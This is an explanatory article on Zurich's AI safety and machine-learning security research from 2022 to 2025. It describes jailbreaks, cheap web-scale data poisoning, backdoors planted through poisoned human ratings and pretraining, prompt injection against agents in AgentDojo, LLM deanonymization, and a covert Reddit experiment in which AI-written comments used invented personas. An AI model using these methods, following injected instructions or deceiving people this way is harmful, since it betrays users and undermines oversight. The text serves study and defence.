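# Zurich as a centre for AI safety and machine-learning security, 2022–2025

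## Zurich in 2022: the universities, the SRI Lab and Tramèr's arrival

Zurich is Switzerland's largest city and has two large universities and Google's biggest engineering site outside the United States. Between 2022 and 2025 it also gained a university group known for breaking the safeguards on language models (the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), several security start-ups, an organised community of people concerned about the risks of advanced AI, and offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the American companies that build the leading models. The term "AI safety hub" describes only some of this activity. A good part of the AI work in Zurich is ordinary product development, and much of the city's best-known AI research is on security, a neighbouring field with different practices and different criteria for what counts as a failure.

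### Safety and security

Researchers in machine-learning security study what an attacker can make a model do, while researchers in AI safety also study what a model may do without one. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two by what they protect. Safety work protects the outside world from the system, and security work protects the system from people who want to exploit it. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is a safety failure, as would be the far more extreme case of an AI system escaping its developers' control. If a stranger tampers with the car's training data, that is a security failure, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The distinction is older than AI; governments negotiated separately over nuclear accidents and malicious attacks, for example.

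The two fields also measure risk differently. Someone worried about accidents can estimate from data how often a fault occurs, and may accept one that occurs once in a million uses. But an attacker who learns how to trigger that fault can do so every time. Security researchers therefore look for the worst case and make little use of averages.

People disagree about which problems matter where AI safety and security overlap. If someone tricks a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb and the explanation is useless, critics of this kind of research see no hazard. Qi and colleagues, including Edoardo Debenedetti of ETH Zurich, respond that the system should still have refused, and that researchers should study how refusals fail before models can reveal more dangerous information. That seems right, though it doesn't settle how much any particular failure matters today. *AI Safety vs. AI Security*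 (2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent, assigning unintentional failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security. That works for most cases, but a model that pursues an aim its developers never chose is hard to classify, because there is no outside attacker, yet anyone guarding against it has to plan as if for an opponent.

Most of the vocabulary comes from the security side. An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a little noise added to a picture of a handwritten 0 can make the model read it as a 9. Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no input change within a stated limit can alter a model's answer, for instance that no change of up to 5 per cent in any pixel can turn that 0 into another digit. Alignment training comes after the main training run and teaches a model to follow its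 developer's rules, often by using human ratings of its answers. It is why a chatbot trained on chemistry texts will decline to explain how to make a nerve agent. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, such as the nerve-agent question presented as a scene in a novel.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. For example, someone might edit web pages that a developer will later collect, so that the model recommends a certain brand. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and it is usually planted through data poisoning. A model with a backdoor might behave normally until a prompt contains an odd code word, then stop refusing harmful requests. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, files or a browser. It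 might read a user's inbox and book the meetings it finds there. Agents also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. The standard example is an email that tells the agent to forward the user's files to a stranger.

### What the city already had

The University of Zurich, founded in 1833, is the largest in Switzerland, with 28,785 students in 2025, according to its *Figures* (2026). ETH Zurich, the federal institute of technology, was founded in 1855 and has about 26,000 students and staff, according to Study in Switzerland, a guide for applicants. Most of the security research took place at ETH.

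ETH had recently brought its AI work together in the ETH AI Center, which opened on 20 October 2020, according to an invitation reprinted by ZHET, a Zurich ethics and technology group. Its core members were 29 professors from seven departments, according to *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich*, an announcement by ELLIS, the European research network the centre was joining. By December 2021, ETH Zurich Foundation's *Researchers looking into AI* (2021) counted around 102 professors from all 16 departments, and 17 doctoral students and 8 postdoctoral researchers on the centre's fellowship programme. A later job notice from the centre gives more than 120 professors and more than 1,500 doctoral students and postdocs. These numbers are very large for such a young centre, but they mostly measure affiliation, since the professors already had posts and groups at ETH. The opening invitation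 promised "trustworthy, accessible, and inclusive AI systems", a much broader aim than safety or security.

Andreas Krause, the centre's chairman, leads a group whose work is closer to safety in an engineer's sense. It studies how machines can learn by trial and error without doing damage during the trials. In 2015 Krause, Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos and Joel Burdick published SafeOpt, a method in which the learner tries a new setting only if even a pessimistic estimate puts the result above a safety threshold. Each trial improves the estimates, so the region the learner may explore grows. The group's ActSafe algorithm (2024) applies the same caution to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. It chooses the actions that would teach it most from those that meet a safety constraint even under a pessimistic estimate. The guarantees depend on how well the learner estimates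 its own uncertainty. This work counts as safety rather than security because it assumes no attacker, though it has little to do with language models.

Google came to Zurich in 2004 with a handful of people, and Google Research later set up a dedicated machine-learning group there. Google's *Zurich calling* reported over 2,000 staff and room for 5,000. When the company opened its completed campus on Europaallee, next to the main station, in June 2022, the site had about 5,000 employees, according to the business promotion agency Greater Zurich Area. Fortune (2023) put the number above 5,000 a year later. The Zurich teams did general AI and software development for products including Search, Maps, Calendar, YouTube and Gmail. Google's presence mattered to safety and security mainly because it brought thousands of skilled engineers to the city. People interested primarily in the risks of advanced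 AI had little more in 2022 than a reading group, Zurich AI Alignment (ZAIA).

### Proofs about small networks

ETH already had a strong group working on the reliability of neural networks. Martin Vechev's Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab) had spent several years on certified robustness, which is difficult because there are too many possible inputs to check one at a time. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a picture of a handwritten 8 in which an attacker may slightly brighten 84 pixels. These changes allow more than 10^1154 different pictures.

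They got around this by using abstract interpretation, a long-established technique for proving things about computer programs without running them. The analyst defines a shape that contains every picture the attacker could produce, then passes it through the network layer by layer, using rules that never lose a possible output. If every point in the final shape gets the same label, no allowed change can alter the network's answer.

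The simplest shape is an interval, and one neuron is enough to see how it works. Take a toy network that looks at two pixels, with brightness x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4. Its single neuron computes z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.3 and then applies a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The network answers "cat" if the result is below 1 and "dog" otherwise. For the original picture z is 0.1, so the answer is "cat". Now let an attacker shift each pixel by up to 0.1, so that x₁ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The sum is smallest when x₁ is low and x₂ is high, and largest the other way round:

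lowest z = 2(0.4) − 3(0.5) + 0.3 = −0.4

highest z = 2(0.6) − 3(0.3) + 0.3 = 0.6

The ReLU turns the interval from −0.4 to 0.6 into one from 0 to 0.6. Every value in it is below 1, the threshold for "dog", so two lines of arithmetic prove that the network answers "cat" for every picture the attacker can produce. If the threshold were 0.5 instead, the proof would fail, as it should, because the pixels 0.6 and 0.3 would be a real adversarial example.

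In a deeper network, the proof can also fail even when the network is robust. Suppose two neurons both pass on the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two values as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this slack can build up until the final bound is useless. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, a study from Google's sister company DeepMind, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that interval bounds can be quite weak on ordinary networks. They got round this by training networks to have tight bounds.

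The SRI Lab mostly worked on better shapes. AI2 could use zonotopes, which are something like boxes with slanted sides and can represent how values change together. It handled image networks with up to 53,000 neurons. In one test, a standard attack made an ordinary network read a 0 as a 9, and AI2 proved that the same attack, at any strength up to the one tested, could not succeed against a network with a particular defence. This certificate was narrow, covering one attack on one picture. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) reported that the lab's next system, DeepZ, verified 97 per cent of the cases on a network of 88,500 hidden units, in 133 seconds on average. DeepPoly followed a year later, in Singh and colleagues' *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. The lab gathered these methods into a public tool, ERAN, for networks that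 read handwritten digits, sort small photographs or give collision warnings to aircraft.

In 2021 Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues extended this work to language in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, which adapted zonotopes to the transformer, the type of network that modern language models use. They certified changes 28 times larger, on average, than the best earlier method could. They also proved for the first time that a transformer would classify a long sequence of words the same way if any of them were replaced with synonyms.

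### Why the proofs stopped short of large language models

Part of the difficulty comes from attention, the operation that sets how much each word in a transformer draws on the others. Attention multiplies together quantities that all depend on the input, so they all vary at once when the input changes. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proved that finding the exact worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard in general, even with only two tokens (words or pieces of words), so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Approximate bounds are still possible, and Ataei's were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of the standard methods. But the tests were on individual heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 of them, and a bound on one head falls far short of a bound on what the whole model will write. *Evaluating and Improving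 the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes abstract interpretation as applicable only to small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will eventually reach models with billions of parameters.

The deeper problem is that it's unclear what to prove, and a faster verifier would not solve it. A certificate needs a limit on the attacker and an exact definition of failure. Researchers had both for images. For example, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255, and the label must stay the same. In *Position*, a paper from ETH and Anthropic, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that jailbreaks offer neither. An attacker may type anything, and "harmful" has no formal definition. A proof that covers synonym substitutions does not cover a completely different prompt.

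One option is to settle for probabilities. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) considers how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a single fixed prompt. The simple approach is to sample answers and count the harmful ones. If n answers are all harmless, the upper end of a 99 per cent confidence interval is 1 − 0.005^(1/n), so a thousand harmless answers are still consistent with a harm rate of about 0.5 per cent. The paper's method instead searches for harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. This gives a rigorous lower bound on the probability of harm, though a buyer would rather have a rigorous upper bound. Either bound would apply only to the prompt tested, and an attacker can choose a different one.

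### Florian Tramèr and the SPY Lab

Florian Tramèr took his doctorate at Stanford under the cryptographer Dan Boneh, with a dissertation on security and privacy in machine learning, according to a profile by Schmidt Sciences, a funder. He spent a year at Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups, before becoming an assistant professor at ETH. His CV lists teaching there from 2022. At ETH he founded the Secure and Private AI Lab, or SPY Lab. Its members have included Debenedetti and Javier Rando, who later went to Anthropic.

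The SPY Lab describes its approach as "designing attacks that probe the worst-case performance of a system" to make the system safer. The approach responds to a long run of defences that seemed strong only because their inventors had tested them against weak attacks. In 2020 Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry tested thirteen published defences against adversarial examples and defeated all of them by studying how each one worked and designing an attack specifically for it. Security researchers call such attacks adaptive, and they expect a defender to assume that the attacker knows the defence.

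Attacks and certificates set lower and upper limits on the share of inputs that a perfect attacker could break. If a classifier gets 1,000 test pictures right, a verifier certifies 900 of them and an attacker finds adversarial examples for 60, the true figure is between 6 and 10 per cent, with 40 pictures unresolved. For large language models, verifiers give no useful upper limit, leaving only the lower limit from attacks, which can only rise as attackers get better. Attacks can prove that a model has failures but can't rule them out, because a better attacker might succeed.

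That last point matters more for language models than it did for image classifiers. An attacker can compute which way to change each pixel of an image and let a program do the rest. Text is made of separate tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts, and Rando and colleagues report that people working by hand still find worse failures than automated methods do. A lab that studies language models in this way therefore depends a good deal on ingenuity.

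The lab's choice of target also made its work interesting to people outside security. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes Tramèr in its mentor profile, *Florian Tramèr*, as studying the worst-case behaviour of "Deep Learning systems" to reduce long-term threats to users' safety and privacy. The Foresight Institute's newer biography, *Florian Tramer*, gives the same purpose but refers to "Large Language Models" instead.

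## 2023–2025: attacks on language models, their training data and their users

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the year Tramèr began teaching at ETH. Until then, most research on adversarial examples had dealt with image classifiers, where a failure is a wrong label. Chatbots gave attackers more targets. An attacker might undo a chatbot's alignment training, and chatbots learned from web pages that strangers control. They could also infer things about people from what those people had written online. Researchers in Zurich studied these problems over the next three years, often with colleagues at Google DeepMind and later Anthropic.

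### Why pictures worked better than words

In June 2023 Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, a group mostly from Google DeepMind that included Tramèr, tested whether alignment training withstands deliberate attacks. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, they used two automated attacks from earlier research to try to make language models produce abusive text. Each attack could insert any sequence of up to 30 tokens into a harmless conversation. The better attack succeeded at most 8 per cent of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot with alignment training, and up to 84 per cent of the time against GPT-2, an older model without such training.

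The attacks could have failed because of the alignment training or because they were weak. To find out which, the researchers tested them on puzzles known to have a solution. After the word "Barack", for example, a language model almost always writes "Obama", but if "Barack" follows "The first name [", the model may well close the bracket instead. The researchers found unlikely continuations of this kind by brute force, then tested whether the attacks could find any text that produced them. Even on GPT-2, the better attack solved only 11 per cent of the puzzles, and 31 per cent when it could use ten times as many tokens. If an attack misses most of the solutions known to exist, its failure on a chatbot is poor evidence that the chatbot is safe.

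Pictures were far easier to exploit. Some open models already accepted images along with text, so an attacker could adjust pixels as in attacks on image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues used this to make models begin their answers with a chosen abusive phrase, after which the models usually continued to be abusive. The attack worked every time on every model they tried. LLaVA needed changes only a fifth to a third as large as the other models did, so a model's design affects how easily it can be attacked.

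The harm in these tests was mild. The researchers mostly counted rude words, and one apparent success was a chatbot that swore and then said it was kidding. When an attacked model did explain how to get away with murder, its advice was poor. But the picture attacks proved that the right input could still produce harmful answers after alignment training. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on such training in much more capable systems, where a single failure might do serious harm. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would work too. Soon afterwards, in July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published automated jailbreaks that were developed on open models but also worked on closed ones, as Rando and Tramèr noted in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023).

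### Datasets that change after someone checks them

By 2023, hundreds of papers had examined what data poisoning could do to a model, but most assumed that the attacker had already got the bad data into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker could do that in practice.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright make it hard to distribute the pictures themselves. Anyone who wants to train a model downloads the pictures from those addresses. LAION-400M, published in 2021, lists about 400 million. Someone who downloads the pictures two years later gets whatever is at those addresses at that time. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and the next owner can put anything at the old addresses. For $60 a year, an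 attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

That is more than enough to do damage. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. In 60 per cent of cases, the model then mislabelled a particular picture in the way they wanted. They also bought some of the expired domains to see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. They served no pictures from the domains, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack and found none.

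Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because AI developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever a page contained when it was taken. The snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order, so a vandal could edit a page just before the program reaches it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2 per cent. A real attacker would probably manage less, because the estimate doesn't account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its power to ban people.

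For the lists of addresses, the researchers proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, so that the downloader can discard any picture that no longer matches. Six of the datasets adopted this. It blocks the attack completely, but it also discards pictures that someone has only resized or compressed. Of 3.3 million pictures in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their originals, so strict checking would have discarded over 60 per cent of those still online. Wikipedia could take its snapshots in random order, or hold each one back for a day while editors remove vandalism. Language models also learn from enormous numbers of ordinary web pages. Neither remedy does much for these, because they have no trusted original and no editors watching them.

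### Backdoors planted by dishonest raters

Alignment training also relies on data from strangers, the people who rate a chatbot's answers. In the usual method, a rater compares two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest rater who added a secret word to harmful prompts and always preferred the more harmful answer. If the attack worked, the chatbot would comply with any harmful request containing the word, even on subjects the attacker had never mentioned, and would otherwise behave normally.

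The reward model was easy to corrupt. An uncorrupted one with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training) scored the safer answer higher about 73 per cent of the time. When the attacker supplied 0.5 per cent of the ratings, or 212 of them, that fell to about 42 per cent on prompts containing the secret word. Accuracy on other prompts didn't fall, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

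Corrupting the chatbot was much harder. The full backdoor appeared only when about 5 per cent of the ratings (some 2,100 in this dataset) were poisoned, while a narrower one, for prompts about murder, needed 3 per cent. One likely reason for the difficulty is that the attacker loses control in the final stage, where the chatbot writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. Rando and Tramèr thought 5 per cent was probably impractical for a real attacker, even though they had made the attack easier by assuming that nobody checked the ratings and that both stages used the same prompts. Their result is mildly reassuring about this kind of attack, at least for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

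A defender who suspects a backdoor has to find its trigger. In 2024 the lab organised a competition on this at SaTML, an academic conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five chatbots, each with its own secret trigger (one was "SpyL4bb"), and $7,000 in prizes for the teams that found the strings producing the most harmful answers. The five models together scored 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the real ones, with lower scores meaning more harm. The best of the 12 valid entries reached −33.4. The runner-up reached −29.7, recovering one trigger exactly and another except for its exclamation mark.

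Both leading teams used a shortcut to achieve these impressive results. The five chatbots all came from the same base model, so the teams could look for tokens whose internal representation differed unusually between one chatbot and the others. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that someone inspecting a suspicious model in practice is unlikely to have four related models to compare it with. The third team did not use this comparison and scored only −20.4. The organisers had also made the backdoors unusually strong by poisoning a quarter of the training data.

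### Why 250 documents can be enough

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) moved the attack to pretraining, the main training run in which a model learns from huge amounts of web text. They did so because a company can't vet the whole web as it can vet its raters. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data, and then gave the models ordinary alignment training. Backdoors that made a model write gibberish or repeat confidential instructions survived this training, as did biases that needed no trigger, such as a preference for one brand of printer. The backdoor meant to switch off a model's refusals did not survive. The gibberish backdoor lasted even when only 0.001 per cent of the data was poisoned.

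Even 0.1 per cent of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, attacks get harder as developers use more data. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, including ETH, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250.

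A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens for each parameter, which gives the smallest model 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, which is a much smaller percentage of the largest model's training data than of the smallest model's.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
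| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed to make up 0.0035% | 250 | about 5,400 |
| Documents that were enough in the experiment | 250 | 250 |

The same 250 poisoned documents worked on the larger model, even though it trained on 22 times as much clean text. If the attack depended on the percentage of poisoned documents, it would have needed about 22 times as many. One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. A bigger training set seems to offer little protection, and it gives an attacker more places to plant the documents.

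Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. Two years earlier, Rando and Tramèr had suggested instead that the percentage mattered more than the number, but they based this on a single comparison, in which going through the prompts twice at 3 per cent gave a weaker backdoor than going through them once at 5 per cent. They had also used reinforcement learning, whereas the later experiments trained models directly on example texts. The newer evidence is stronger for the kinds of training it covers, but it may not apply to training on human ratings.

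Anthropic restricts the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic alignment training, so their work doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a commercial chatbot drop its refusals. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect.

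Souly and colleagues also left open whether more complex behaviour, such as an AI agent doing something malicious, would take more poisoned documents. Their own backdoor only changed what a model wrote. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies the more worrying case of agents, and whether a backdoor planted in pretraining can last through all of an agent's later training and still make it act maliciously.

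### Identifying people from what they write

In 2023 the SRI Lab, which had spent years on proofs about small networks, turned to a harm that language models can cause even when they work correctly. A capable model can infer facts about strangers that their posts don't state. In one of the lab's examples, someone complains online about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, concluded that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

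In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine models to guess up to eight personal details about each of 520 real Reddit users from their comments, 5,814 in total. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95.2 per cent of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8 per cent) and place of birth (92.7), and least accurate on education (67.8) and income (62.5), with location at 86.2. The researchers estimated the cost at a hundredth, and the time at 1/240, of what human readers would need.

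The researchers worked out the correct answers themselves from the Reddit posts, without asking the users. They used search engines and the names of the forums to help, and kept only the answers they were fairly sure of. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with careful human readers, who may have made some of the same mistakes as GPT-4. The researchers had also picked forums where people tend to reveal personal details. Even so, a model that can match a patient human at this task for a hundredth of the cost makes it feasible to infer personal details about a great many people.

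After a commercial tool had removed places, names, ages and dates, GPT-4 still identified the location correctly about 55 per cent of the time, from clues such as regional slang.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) went beyond inferring people's age, sex and city to identifying them by name. The group, which came from ETH, MATS and Anthropic and again included Tramèr, gave an AI agent descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and had it search the web for their names. It got 226 of them right (67 per cent) and 25 wrong, and made no guess for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

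All 338 users had linked to their LinkedIn pages from their profiles, so the researchers could remove the links and names and still check the agent's answers. Such users aren't trying very hard to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. The results of a second method, which matches profiles in bulk, varied greatly with the setting. With the threshold set so that 99 per cent of its matches were correct, it linked 45.1 per cent of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, but only 2.8 per cent of Reddit users across different film forums. The agent also had some success with people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details, and the agent apparently identified 9 of the 33 who had talked about their past research.

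### The experiment on r/changemyview

Staab and colleagues also considered a chatbot that coaxes personal details out of people in conversation. They decided that testing this on real people would raise serious ethical concerns, so they had models play the users. A group at the University of Zurich, which is separate from ETH, did experiment on real people when it studied whether AI could change their opinions.

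Between November 2024 and March 2025, the group posted AI-written arguments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The people it argued with didn't know that they were in an experiment or that a model had written the replies. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported a total of 1,783 comments. Willison (2025) noted in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. Some comments included invented life stories, with personas such as a male survivor of sexual assault and a Black man who disagreed with Black Lives Matter, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*.

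Particle News' *University of Zurich halts AI study after Reddit experiment sparks legal action* reports that the bots also tailored their arguments to users' demographics and earned 137 "deltas", which the forum's users award to comments that change their minds. That is one delta for every 13 comments, which suggests that the arguments were often persuasive, but the number means little without a comparison with human commenters on the same threads. Some deltas may also reflect sympathy for a made-up trauma rather than the quality of the argument.

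The forum's moderators told users about the experiment on 26 April 2025, after the researchers had contacted them, and filed an ethics complaint with the university. They objected to the deception and the lack of consent, and they didn't accept that the study had been necessary. In Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), they pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the same forum without experimenting on unwitting people. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Their reply addressed the broken rule but not the more serious complaint about consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, said that study participants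 have to know about the risks, even if the risks are low.

The university's ethics committee had seen the project in April 2024 as one of four planned tests, the only one with AI bots, according to Swissinfo. The committee warned that it would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding, a spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university also promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such projects. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

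## 2024–2026: securing AI agents, testing defences and founding companies

By 2024, developers were connecting language models to email, calendars and bank accounts. An attacker who fooled one of these AI agents could make it take actions, whereas fooling a chatbot only produced bad text.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. An attacker wrote that email and hid a line in it telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A chatbot that can only write would at worst give an odd reply. An agent with access to the mail program may forward the inbox, and the user may never notice. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the model receives the request and the email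 as one stream of text, and that there is no known reliable way to make it obey one and treat the other only as information.

### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often such attacks succeed against agents working in simulated offices, bank accounts and travel agencies. The researchers came from the SPY Lab and Invariant Labs, a start-up with close ties to the lab.

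Each test pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. The user might ask the agent to pay a bill described in a file, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The attacker's instructions are somewhere the agent will look while doing the user's task. A defence is anything added to the agent to stop it following them, such as a filter that looks for suspicious text. After each run, a short program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker got any money. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

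AgentDojo scores usefulness and security separately, since an agent could be perfectly secure by refusing every task. It measures the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly during an attack, and the share of attacks that succeed. The researchers combined every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment, which gave 629 tests. A later version has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026), and all the added tests are in the office environment.

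| Environment | User tasks, 2024 | Attackers' goals, 2024 | Tests, 2024 | Tests, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

The models of 2024 completed less than 66 per cent of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded less than 25 per cent of the time against the best agents, but one worked against OpenAI's GPT-4o 47.7 per cent of the time. It was a message that addressed the model and the user by name and told the model it had to do something important first. The success rate roughly halved when the message wrongly called GPT-4o "Claude". In the Slack environment, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92 per cent of the time. More capable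 models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

One simple defence had the agent choose its tools before it read anything untrusted. An agent summarising emails needs a tool to read them but not one to send them, so an injected instruction to send one fails. This cut the attacks' success rate to 7.5 per cent. The defence can't help when the user's task requires the tools the attacker needs, as in 17 per cent of the tests. The reminder to Bob is one such case, because the assistant needs to send email.

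In May 2025, AgentDojo won a first prize in SafeBench, a competition for benchmarks that measure AI risks. The US standards agency NIST used AgentDojo to test agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US government's own version, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, fixed bugs, dropped some poor tasks and added attacks that steal data in bulk from the office environment. These attacks were later added to the original.

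Newer models resist the original attacks much better. In *The Same Zero* (2026), four standard attacks on the banking tasks succeeded only 4.3 per cent of the time against an undefended agent running on DeepSeek-chat. Choosing tools in advance reduced that to zero, but it also cut the share of completed tasks from 86.6 to 25.0 per cent. An audit found 11 attacks that AgentDojo's official checks had missed, so a score of zero may not mean that every attack failed.

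Part of the improvement may also be due to the age of the attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a newer DeepSeek model with a filter called PIGuard, which stopped every one of the fixed attacks. Attacks that AutoDojo generated automatically still succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time, more often than the fixed ones had with no filter. Harder tasks also make a difference. In *AgentDyn* (2026), attacks on a model with one of the strongest defences, Meta SecAlign, succeeded 1.9 per cent of the time on AgentDojo but more than four times as often on a new benchmark with less predictable tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues had expected something like this and designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks. Work in 2025 on adaptive attackers found that published defences were generally fragile, so a low score means little unless the evaluation includes such attackers.

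### CaMeL

An alternative is to assume that attackers will fool the model and to limit the damage they can do. Researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich took this approach in 2025 with CaMeL, whose first author was again Debenedetti. CaMeL extends Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models and let only one of them read untrusted text.

The first model, which CaMeL's designers call privileged, sees the user's request and nothing else. It turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. For the reminder to Bob, the program might look like this:

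```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and attaches a tag recording where the email came from and who may read it. On the second line, it passes the email to the other, quarantined model, which can read but has no tools. The hidden instruction to forward the inbox has no effect, because the quarantined model can't forward anything and the privileged model never sees the email.

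The attacker could more subtly write that Bob has a new address, which is really the attacker's. The quarantined model may well accept this. Having two models doesn't help, because the plan is still correct and only the address is wrong. But the interpreter tracks where the address came from, so the address inherits the email's tag. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy, for example that the agent may write only to trusted recipients. Because the new address isn't trusted, the interpreter either blocks the message or asks the user to approve it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these policies as small Python functions that check the tool, the data going into it and the tags on that data, then allow or deny the call.

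Researchers had struggled to prove anything useful about large language models themselves. CaMeL partly avoids this problem by putting its safeguards in the software around the models, so they do not depend on a model recognising an attack.

The safeguards reduce the number of tasks that agents complete. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded when CaMeL was run on AgentDojo, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The rival system completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test set-up, which may have lowered its score. However, Garby, Gordon and Sands also found, in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), that switching on CaMeL's policies halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

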